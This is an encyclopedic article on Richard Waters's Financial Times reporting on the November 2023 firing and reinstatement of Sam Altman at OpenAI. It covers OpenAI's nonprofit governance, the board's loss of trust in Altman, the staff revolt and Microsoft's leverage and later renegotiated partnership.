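# Richard Waters's Financial Times reporting on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

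## Richard Waters, the FT's coverage and OpenAI before the crisis

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and investors had pressed for his return, Altman was chief executive again and three of the four directors behind the firing were leaving the board. Richard Waters covered the episode from San Francisco for the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper.

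OpenAI's directors sat on the board of a charity and owed their duty to its mission, the safe development of AI, not to the investors who had put billions of dollars into the company it controlled. Sam Altman's firing strained that arrangement. Whether it failed, and why, depends on fairly mundane facts, such as what the directors told investors and when, who could withhold money, and where the staff could go. Business reporters collect such facts, so the FT's account matters to anyone who wants to know how much a safety-minded board can do inside an AI company.

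### Waters at the Financial Times

Waters covered finance before technology. According to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Richard Waters*, the FT jobs in London included accountancy and taxation correspondent, securities industry correspondent and editor of international capital markets. Waters then spent nine years in New York, working as Wall Street reporter, bureau chief and the paper's first information industries editor, a job that covered technology, telecommunications and media worldwide. Waters next became West Coast editor, covering the technology industry. An author's note in Spectra, an online magazine of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, gives the same title and places Waters in San Francisco. Waters later became a columnist.

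The museum's biography of Waters lists prizes including a 1992 British Press Award, shared with the team that covered the scandal at BCCI, a failed international bank, and a 2004 corporate finance reporting award for coverage of Google's stock market flotation. By November 2023 Waters had been writing about the money behind Silicon Valley for most of two decades.

### The articles and their authors

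Nine FT pieces from 17 to 24 November 2023 cover most of the story. Waters has a confirmed credit on three of them and sole credit on none. The other six can accurately be attributed only to the FT.

Five are news reports:

- *OpenAI schism leads to Sam Altman's ousting* covers the firing and the first reactions on Friday 17 November, with some early analysis of what rivals might gain. Waters is not confirmed as an author.
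- *OpenAI's Sam Altman ousted over 'breakdown in communication', memo says* covers a memo that OpenAI's chief operating officer sent to staff on Saturday 18 November. Waters is not confirmed as an author.
- *Board battles over OpenAI's future exposed by Sam Altman sacking* reconstructs the weekend. A longer version is available under licence as The Irish Times' *'I've never seen anything like this'* (2023). Neither version shows a byline, so Waters is not confirmed.
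- The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) is a licensed FT report of 21 November, with additional reporting from Bloomberg. Waters is not confirmed as an author.
- *OpenAI directors in talks with Sam Altman on rejoining board* has a shared byline: Waters, George Hammond and Madhumita Murgia. Google News listed it beside stories about the staff's threat to quit.

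The remaining four are analysis or commentary:

- *The Sam Altman effect*, a profile from the Monday of the crisis, ends with a line crediting Waters with additional reporting. That is a contributor's credit, and the profile's judgements of Altman belong to its main author and to the people it quotes.
- *OpenAI/Microsoft* is from Lex, the FT's unsigned column of financial comment. Nothing connects it to Waters.
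- *How Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI became a threat* came out after Altman's return. OODA Loop, a news site, carried its opening under another headline, *OpenAI turmoil exposes threat to Microsoft's investment*. Waters is not confirmed as an author.
- *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley* (2023) is a long essay that Waters wrote with John Thornhill, a colleague at the FT. It is the fullest interpretation of the crisis with Waters's name on it, and half the credit is Thornhill's.

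The weekend reconstruction needs to be used with some care. The Irish Times printed it after Altman had returned, adding paragraphs at the end about the staff letter and the reinstatement, but most of the text still describes the situation as of Sunday night. It also resembles the joint essay on the rift. The reconstruction calls the investors' campaign "exactly the kind of outside pressure" that OpenAI's structure was meant to prevent, and the essay calls Microsoft's campaign "an example of the outside influence" that the structure was meant to resist. Waters may have worked on both, but it is equally possible that one writer borrowed a colleague's background paragraph, as happens daily on newspapers, so the resemblance is too little evidence to assign a byline.

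Earlier in 2023, the FT had interviewed several of the people involved in the crisis. The Microsoft analysis cites an interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, admitted a "mutual dependence" between his company and OpenAI. The memo story draws on interviews with Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, in June, Helen Toner, one of its directors, in October, and Altman in early November, when he spoke of "a moral imperative" to build technology that could improve everyone's life. Both articles credit the interviews to the paper without naming an interviewer, so they show that the FT had access to these people but not whether Waters himself did.

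### From charity to capped-profit company

Altman, Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley investors and entrepreneurs founded OpenAI as a charity in 2015, with Altman and Musk as its first co-chairs. Its aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for everyone's benefit. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary slightly. The rift essay describes it as human-level machine intelligence, while The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* describes a program that outperforms humans on most intellectual tasks. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. The difference between matching people and surpassing them matters because OpenAI later made commercial rights depend on whether AGI had arrived.

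The founders' group pledged $1bn, but OpenAI says it received only about $130m of that. The researchers had settled on building ever-larger language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, and this was getting steadily more expensive. The models needed more computing power than donations would cover, and the people who could build them commanded high salaries.

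In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary under the charity and took $1bn from Microsoft. Under the terms The Economist describes, investors could earn back at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10m investment could return no more than $1bn. Anything above the cap went to the charity. The cap was already generous, and OpenAI later changed the rules so that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. OpenAI also reserved the right to reinvest all profits until it had built AGI, so investors had no guarantee of seeing any money before then.

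OpenAI's nonprofit owned and controlled a management company, which controlled the capped-profit subsidiary and a holding company for the stakes of employees and investors. The holding company owned most of the subsidiary, and Microsoft had a minority stake. Outsiders could therefore own a large share of the profits without any say over who ran the business. That decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, on which investors had no seat.

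The same board would decide whether and when OpenAI had achieved AGI. This was potentially its most valuable power, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI did not intend AGI to earn investors a return. On paper, a handful of directors could one day exclude the company's most lucrative product from its main commercial contract by declaring it AGI.

Altman's position was unusual because he said he held no equity in OpenAI, which ought to have kept his interests close to those of the charity. *The Sam Altman effect* quotes one unnamed person who called this the "ultimate power move" because it helped Altman, who was already rich, persuade others of his good faith. These views could both be right, since a chief executive without shares has less reason to chase profit but also gives the board less leverage over him.

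The structure had a weakness that was visible well before November 2023. The directors had authority over the company but no independent way to fund it, so if they acted against the investors' wishes, they would still need someone to pay for the computers. The charity had raised about $130m in donations. Microsoft's first investment was more than seven times that, and its later commitments were far larger.

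### The board of November 2023

OpenAI's bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a majority of the directors appoint or remove any member of the board. They could do so by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the person concerned. The board, not shareholders, chose new directors, and it was, in The Economist's phrase, "answerable only to itself".

The board's membership changed considerably. The earliest tax filings show three directors: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, an OpenAI employee. By 2017 Greg Brockman, a co-founder, had joined, along with Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity Open Philanthropy. Two years later the board had eight members, and Musk had left after falling out with Altman over OpenAI's direction. In 2023 three directors resigned: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Their departures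 got little attention at the time, but they reduced the board from nine members to six, so a majority required four votes instead of five.

Three of the six who remained were co-founders working at the company:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive, who had earlier run Y Combinator, Silicon Valley's best-known programme for start-ups.
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, who had come from the payments company Stripe.
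- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind the AI boom. Since July 2023 he had also been one of the leaders of a team working out how to control AI systems more capable than people.

The other three came from outside:

- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former Facebook executive.
- Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.
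- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to fire Altman. The FT's first long report, published on the night of the firing, relied only on Brockman's account of the vote, and Brockman had just been removed as chair and resigned. Within days, the paper's weekend reconstruction stated it as fact, and The Economist named the same four directors.

Much of the early commentary on the vote focused on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their resources. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord shaped the movement. Long-termism, which grew out of it, holds that the interests of people far in the future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. On that view, preventing future generations from existing would be about as bad as anything could be, and many long-termists count runaway AI among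 the most likely causes.

The FT was not quite consistent in describing the board's ties to effective altruism. The weekend reconstruction calls Toner and McCauley "adherents" of the movement. A few days later, Waters and Thornhill say only that the two "have connections to" it, and note that both serve with Ord on the advisory board of the Center for the Governance of AI. The later wording is safer, since an advisory post doesn't show what a person believes. Neither article ties Sutskever or D'Angelo to the movement, and without those two the motion would have had two votes out of six.

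In the October interview, which the memo story quotes, Toner had already told the FT that most AI executives were taking the risks seriously and wanted to do the right thing, but also stood to profit from what they built. She wanted outside oversight "not just by the boards of the companies" but by regulators and the wider public.

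## The firing and the weekend after it, 17 to 20 November 2023

### Friday and Saturday

The FT's first long report, *OpenAI schism leads to Sam Altman's ousting*, treated the firing as an industry story. OpenAI's lead in generative AI was suddenly in doubt, and the FT expected a scramble as new alliances formed around the people leaving.

There was decent evidence for this. Brockman, whom the board had expected to stay on as president, quit within four hours. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, wrote on X that he couldn't wait to see what Altman did next. Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, hinted at backing a new company from Altman and Brockman, even though Sequoia already owned a small stake in OpenAI. Another venture capitalist, Matt McIlwain of Madrona, saw an opening for Amazon's cloud business, which had backed several AI companies.

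The FT's only evidence of why Altman was fired was the board's statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The report sensibly does not mention AI safety.

By Saturday the coverage had turned to the investors. The Financial Times' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO* (2023) credits Waters with additional reporting from San Francisco, bringing the number of FT pieces with a confirmed credit for him to four. It describes a "counter-coup" in which Microsoft, several venture capital firms and some employees were looking for ways to remove the board and bring Altman back. Investors could refuse to put in more money, and employees could leave. One leading investor expected to succeed by the end of the weekend, while other funds hedged by promising to support Altman wherever he went.

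Someone involved in the effort told the FT that the directors had harmed the company, and that a board's first rule in "a real company where there's a fiduciary responsibility" is to do no harm. OpenAI's directors did have a fiduciary responsibility, but it was to the mission, as the article had explained just before the quote.

### The board holds out

According to the FT's weekend reconstruction, in The Irish Times, Sutskever told Altman late on Thursday 16 November that the board wanted to talk to him at noon the next day. On Friday the four directors fired Altman over Google Meet, minutes before OpenAI announced it. Among the other executives, only Murati, the chief technology officer, knew in advance, because the board wanted her to become interim chief executive. By Friday night three senior engineers had resigned.

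On Saturday the staff gathered at the San Francisco office, where one investor said everyone was in but no one was working. Some of the people pressing for Altman's return expected a deal that evening, but no agreement came, and an informal deadline on Sunday afternoon also passed. Late that night Sutskever told the staff that Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, would be the new interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them.

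The directors explained nothing during this time, and the FT found people on Altman's side who were surprised that the board had not tried to win support inside or outside the company. The directors were hardly more open with their own executives. In 2025 Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published an account based on insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from it, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise.

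### The staff letter

On Monday the staff wrote to the board that it had "undermined our mission and company" and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. *The Sam Altman effect*, the FT's profile, reported more than 500 signatures that morning. By the end of the day, 747 of about 770 employees, or 97%, had signed. Sutskever signed too, after apologising publicly for his part in the firing.

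A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the FT, whose report appeared in The Irish Times, that the three remaining directors were still willing to see whether employees would actually leave. Their position was getting worse. Venture capitalists were considering legal action, rival companies were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, had called on Shear to quit less than a day after he started the job.

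The 97% figure is poor evidence of what employees thought of the board's case against Altman. Few of them knew what the case was. They also had money at stake, because the firing had put in doubt a sale of up to $1bn of employees' shares, as the FT had reported on Saturday in its story about an internal memo. Two of the best-informed signatories, Sutskever and Murati, had themselves complained about Altman. Sutskever later testified that he signed to try to stop the company from being destroyed, and Murati told the same court that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

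### Explanations at the time

In the memo, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote that the board had not acted because of "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", and called the affair a breakdown in communication. On the same day, an investor gave the FT a different explanation: "They had an argument about moving too fast. That's it." By Sunday night, someone with direct knowledge of the board's thinking had told the paper that there was "no one big problem" and that the directors "couldn't believe what Sam told them". After his appointment, Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023).

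The investor's explanation fits badly with the rest, and the investor was probably in a poor position to know. The FT reported that by Sunday night the board had still not given any investor a clear reason. The investor's very confident "That's it" was therefore most likely a rumour or a guess.

It was reasonable, though, to guess that a dispute over speed had led to the firing. People familiar with the company told the FT about a widening split between those who wanted to release products quickly and those who put safety first. Sutskever had told a staff meeting that removing Altman was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", and some employees took this as a comment on pace, Platformer reported. In its reconstruction, the FT presented the dispute as one possible cause and said it was still unclear what had finally prompted the firing.

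The two denials also call for some caution. Lightcap wrote that the firing "took us all by surprise", so he had at most a day to find out why the directors did it. Shear presumably got his information from the directors, who had just hired him. He also denied only a "specific disagreement" over safety, which doesn't rule out safety as a factor altogether, and he didn't elaborate.

The FT reported another possible cause. A person with knowledge of the situation said board members were worried about Altman's attempt to raise as much as $100bn for a new chip company. The worry may well have added to the distrust, but the former directors' later public accounts focus on honesty and oversight.

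### Later evidence: trust rather than pace

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not fired him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had given its reasons accurately.

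This review calls for some caution because the board that commissioned it had taken over as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released a few paragraphs of findings instead of a report. In their New Yorker investigation of Altman, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (April 2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that some OpenAI directors had told them doubts about the review's integrity might make another one necessary. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Still, the finding that the November statement was accurate helps the directors who had lost, and a board committed to Altman had no obvious motive to make it up.

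WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it justified removal. The Financial Times reported that the review had found no evidence of Altman pushing products out at an unsafe pace. This goes further than OpenAI's published summary, which covers only whether worries about pace had motivated the directors.

The directors' accounts are very close to what the FT's source told the paper that Sunday. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that the four who fired Altman had decided "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Two years later she and others testified in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026,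 *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The FT correctly reported the board's reason within about two days of the firing, though that doesn't make the reason fair, and Altman disputes it. He told the court that he had not tried to deceive the directors and felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The trial didn't settle the dispute, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims on that basis.

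### What the directors were complaining about

What the FT lacked in November 2023 was the content of the complaints. The main examples that have come out since are these:

- Toner said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that it "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.
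- In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner later learned that it had approved one. This comes from the summary of Hagey's account.
- Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it from an employee on her way out of the meeting, Farrow and Marantz write.
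- Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175m, which surprised the directors when they found out. He said he did not benefit from it.

None of these alone would obviously get a chief executive fired. Toner said that Altman always had an innocuous explanation, which is why the board took so long to act. Farrow and Marantz similarly found that the internal documents they reviewed contained an accumulation of alleged deceptions but no single decisive piece of evidence.

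In both GPT-4 cases the complaint was about candour, but what Altman had allegedly misreported or left out was a safety review. A board could be troubled by this without having any view on whether the company was moving too fast, because it would only have to doubt that it would hear about a problem. Sutskever made the connection explicitly in the material that Farrow and Marantz quote, writing that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. The investor was therefore right that safety was involved, but wrong about what the complaint was. Shear's careful denial and WilmerHale's finding are both compatible with safety having mattered a great deal to the directors.

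### Where the evidence came from

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the outside directors' request, he compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. (The New Yorker's figure of about 70 pages may include a separate memo on Brockman.) He said in an October 2025 deposition that he had been waiting for a board on which most members were not obviously friendly with Altman, which he got after the three resignations of 2023.

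He also said in the deposition that most of the screenshots came from Murati. The FT's reconstruction had called her "a close Altman lieutenant" who learned of the firing only because she would have to take over. That described her formal position but left out her part in the case against Altman. She testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and sometimes deceived her, but that she still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

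This may partly explain the board's silence, which baffled everyone the FT spoke to. If the directors had published their evidence, they would have exposed the interim chief executive they had just appointed as the source of much of it. No director has given that reason on record, so it remains an inference.

The evidence also had weaknesses. Sutskever acknowledged in the deposition that he had taken Murati's word for several of the episodes and had not spoken to the other people involved. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale likewise found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever said the discussions were kept secret because Altman would have found a way to make them go away had he known of them. He may have been right, but the secrecy also meant that nobody tested the case before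 the board acted.

### Investors as sources

Investors supplied much of the descriptive detail and some of the analysis in the FT's weekend coverage, largely because they were willing to talk when the directors weren't. Their influence is easiest to see in the forecasts. On Saturday the FT reported, with attribution, that investors were confident the board would give way within a day or so, but it held out until Tuesday.

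They also helped spread the story about speed. thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, argues that the AI safety explanation was a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone worried about AI escaping human control. The investor quoted on Saturday partly fits that description, because the investor wanted Altman back and had good reason to make the quarrel sound slight. But Sutskever's remark to the staff had encouraged the same reading, and he was not Altman's ally that weekend. The FT also printed the competing explanation as soon as it had a source for it, which a paper simply repeating the investors' account would not have done.

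The FT covered Altman's own campaign less than the investors'. It noted that he "astutely played on the emotions" of the staff in his posts on X. It did not report on the "war room" at his house, where he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to what he told Farrow and Marantz. It also did not mention the reports McCauley received that he and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", or the board's search for a way out. Sutskever said in his deposition that the directors held a call that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about merging the two companies. The talks ended almost at once.

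*The Sam Altman effect* came closest to the board's point of view. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that Altman's gift for winning people over and shaping situations "makes him impossible to oversee". The profile presented this as a comment on his character, but it was also roughly the directors' reason for firing him.

The investors most influenced the FT's description of the choice facing the board on Sunday. In the reconstruction, an investor says the directors could stand firm and risk wrecking the company, and with it any hope of building safe AI, or compromise and keep the mission alive. Both options rest on the assumption that the mission needed OpenAI to survive. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that when executives made this argument to the directors, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission.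 He disagreed with her, and by Monday he had signed the letter.

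## Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI and its part in Altman's return

Microsoft had the most to lose of any OpenAI investor from a breakdown, because it was selling products built on OpenAI's models. The FT argued in *How Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI became a threat* that Nadella's early bet on OpenAI had given Microsoft a huge lead in generative AI, but had also tied that lead to a company Microsoft did not control. Waters is not a confirmed author of the article, though he and his FT colleague Tabby Kinder had earlier written together about Microsoft's $10bn bet on OpenAI.

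Much of Microsoft's lead came from concentrating on one supplier. Microsoft tuned its hardware to run OpenAI's models, which lowered costs and let OpenAI cut prices faster than its rivals. Nadella told investors that this produced "very, very high leverage of the one model". The FT argued that the same integration made OpenAI hard to replace.

The FT described the crisis as exposing problems that had drawn little attention before, though Nadella had already raised them inside Microsoft. In 2022, before the $10bn investment, he wrote to colleagues: "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft." IBM had hired the young Microsoft in the 1980s to write the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up the larger company. A few months after that email, Nadella complained to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that "all the IP is with OpenAI" and that spending so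 much without "control of destiny" made no sense. Both emails came out at the Musk trial, which the FT covered in *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was 'amateur city'* (2026).

### Microsoft's leverage and its limits

Microsoft had committed $13bn to OpenAI: $1bn in 2019, $2bn in 2021 and $10bn in 2023. One person familiar with the relationship told the FT that some of this would not be paid until OpenAI met future commitments. Much of the $10bn was cloud computing instead of cash, according to Goldman's *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* (2024). OpenAI ran its models in Microsoft's data centres and had no other cloud provider, so a quarrel with Microsoft would have threatened OpenAI's access to computing as well as its funding.

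This leverage had affected OpenAI's priorities before the crisis. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, including Murati's notes from 2022. She recorded that the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year was $100m in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said OpenAI must reach it to justify the next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response.

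Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, which Nadella emphasised in public. On the day of the firing, he said in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft had a long-term agreement "with full access to everything we need". In an interview that month, he said that no customer need worry if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the rights, the people, the computing power and the data. The Argentine business newspaper El Cronista carries the remark in its Spanish version of an FT feature from August 2024.

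That was too confident, because the licence excluded AGI and covered only technology, not researchers. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft could have kept selling the existing models, but it would have needed OpenAI's people, or others as good, to build the next ones.

The FT wrote that Microsoft had "no direct say in how the company is run". This was right about the choice of chief executive, since Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it left out an important contractual right. Under the 2019 agreement, certain "Major Decisions" needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners (the investors in the capped-profit subsidiary), weighted by how much each had invested. GeekWire found that Microsoft, which had contributed 85%, had an effective veto over changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

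Microsoft could therefore block a reorganisation of OpenAI but could not stop the board from firing Altman. If the veto still applied in full in November 2023, the directors would probably have needed Microsoft's consent for the merger with Anthropic that they briefly discussed.

Microsoft got almost no warning of the firing. Murati phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. In May 2026 Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him first, as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He told the jury that he kept asking why the board had fired Altman but never got a specific answer, and said, "It was amateur city as far as I'm concerned."

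Nadella's testimony is good evidence of how the directors handled the firing but not of whether they were right to do it. He agreed under questioning that a lack of candour would be grounds for firing a chief executive. He had no details to judge the charge by, though, and he suggested that there may have been some "jealousies". He was also testifying for a defendant, Microsoft, which Musk had accused of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity. But Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, was about as critical of the process when he testified later that day, and added that the directors' legal advice "wasn't very good".

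The directors had no duty to consult an investor, but leaving Microsoft out may have been unwise because OpenAI still needed Microsoft's computers.

### The hiring offer

Late on Sunday 19 November, after the board had chosen Shear, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. In the same statement he said Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to getting to know Shear. The two promises were hard to reconcile, because the new team would have to come largely from Shear's staff.

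Microsoft had started preparing well before the announcement. By Saturday evening its lawyers had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and planned to file them when the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Nadella forwarded this to Altman, who replied "kk". Until Sunday night, Microsoft's most recent public statement was that it was committed to Murati and her team.

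The FT's first report on the offer had the headline *Microsoft hires former OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, which made the move sound more settled than it was. Warren and Lawler (2023) wrote in The Verge that after a round of interviews on Monday, Nadella didn't seem to know whether Altman would come. Scott then promised to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined Microsoft.

The offer greatly strengthened the people pressing the board, because it made the staff's written threat to leave believable. Hundreds of researchers can't easily find work together at short notice, and those who leave a start-up usually give up their unvested shares. Microsoft could afford to compensate them, and it had the computers they needed and a licence to the technology they had been working on.

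Nadella described a more defensive motive. He testified that "we wanted to hang on to the band" and that he was trying to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. In a deposition he said that the offer was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave for a competitor. His account is plausible, and announcing the offer could protect Microsoft while also putting pressure on the board.

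The FT noted that Microsoft seemed able to hire much of OpenAI's talent without paying extra to buy the company. But the court documents show that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25bn, nearly twice everything it had committed to OpenAI, mostly because it would have had to match employees' pay and unvested shares. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the Monday that Microsoft might also still owe OpenAI billions under its existing contracts and lose some of what it had already invested.

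The FT saw that rebuilding OpenAI inside Microsoft would be difficult. Microsoft would have acquired an expensive research unit with a very different culture, when it already had many of the benefits of OpenAI's technology without owning the company. The FT also thought the plan might attract regulators' attention. Its source for this was an unnamed Google executive with an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern was reasonable.

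In March 2024 Microsoft made a smaller deal, paying $650m to Inflection, an AI start-up, to license its technology and hire much of its staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid merger review. Absorbing most of OpenAI, a far more important company, would have raised the same question.

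### Microsoft's influence over the new board

Once Altman's return looked possible, Microsoft used its influence on the choice of directors. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman exchanged texts with Nadella and Scott about who might join the board. He asked whether one person would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Scott wrote "Strong strong no" about a candidate. Smith later joined the conversation and praised two other candidates.

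GeekWire calls this "something closer to a shadow veto". As far as anyone can tell with the names redacted, the phrase is fair for the people Microsoft rejected, but Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Smith thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, whom he called smart but "so mercurial". Summers joined the board after Altman said he would accept him to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?"

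Musk's side chose these exhibits to support its case, so they are a partial record. They also show Microsoft advising Altman rather than negotiating with the old directors itself. But the FT's description of a company "hoping for governance changes" understates what Microsoft was doing. That night Nadella said publicly that he was "encouraged by the changes to the OpenAI board", without mentioning that he and his colleagues had discussed candidates for it.

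### Customers, regulators and other suppliers

The FT quoted Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who said that momentum behind Microsoft's new AI services "has been broken" and expected many buyers to hesitate. Some customers may have delayed, but any pause seems to have been short. By August 2024 Nadella was reporting 60,000 customers for Azure AI, Microsoft's cloud AI service, up more than 60% on a year earlier. There is no sign of lasting damage in these figures. Brent Thill, an analyst at Jefferies who told the FT that not much had changed, was more accurate about sales.

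Altman had asked Microsoft for billions of dollars more in the autumn of 2023, and Nadella was at first willing. After the firing, Nadella reconsidered, and Microsoft withheld the money for months while OpenAI kept asking, the New York Times reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying* (2024). The directors' failed attempt to remove Altman therefore seems to have made Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, more cautious even after he returned.

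The FT was also right that the deal for Altman's return left OpenAI's governance problems unsolved. Microsoft's immediate gain was an observer seat, which let it attend board meetings but not vote. This was modest protection, because if the directors could still act by written consent, without meeting, an observer might have missed another sudden firing.

Regulators nevertheless took an interest in the seat. In December 2023 Britain's competition authority asked whether the partnership, "including recent developments", amounted to a merger, and the FTC was also making inquiries, according to the Financial Times' *UK and US regulators examine Microsoft's ties to OpenAI* (2023). Smith replied that the only change was the observer. Microsoft had given up the seat by August 2024, under pressure from the FTC's investigation of the partnership.

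The forecast that Microsoft would diversify beyond OpenAI was the safest of the three, because Microsoft had already begun offering other companies' models. In 2024 it invested in the French start-up Mistral, put $1.5bn into G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, and released Phi-3, a family of small models. The FT had expected small models to be a strength of Microsoft's own researchers. Microsoft also listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report.

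It is unclear how much of this diversification followed from the crisis. Navrina Singh, a former Microsoft employee who runs Credo AI, told the FT that she had seen no diversification strategy before November 2023. Eric Boyd, the Microsoft executive who managed the OpenAI relationship, said that at least for him there had been no particular strategic change. Boyd had good reason to play down any rift, but several of the investments would have made sense without one.

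### The renegotiated partnership

The veto that the FT had left out became very useful to Microsoft in 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn OpenAI's capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. A large investment led by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of the year.

The October 2025 agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company and removed the cap on its returns. OpenAI promised to buy $250bn of Azure services. Its board could no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI, because an independent panel would have to confirm any such declaration and Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology until 2032 either way. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business. Six days later, OpenAI signed a $38bn deal with Amazon.

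The companies loosened the arrangement again in April 2026. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models, though new products must still launch on Azure first, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), an FT report published under licence by The Irish Times. Microsoft would keep receiving 20% of OpenAI's product revenue until 2030, subject to a new cap, and the companies dropped the AGI clause. Someone who knew Microsoft's thinking told the FT that the company had traded exclusivity for "certainty" and was also glad to be free of "the constant drama at OpenAI".

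This nearly reversed the bargain the FT had described in 2023. Microsoft then had privileged access to the leading models, but OpenAI's board could cut off its access to future ones. By 2026 Microsoft's access was more secure but less privileged. It had also invested in Anthropic (Lee, 2026, *Microsoft Has Lost Its AI Sparkle*), and in June it was promoting advanced models of its own, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026).

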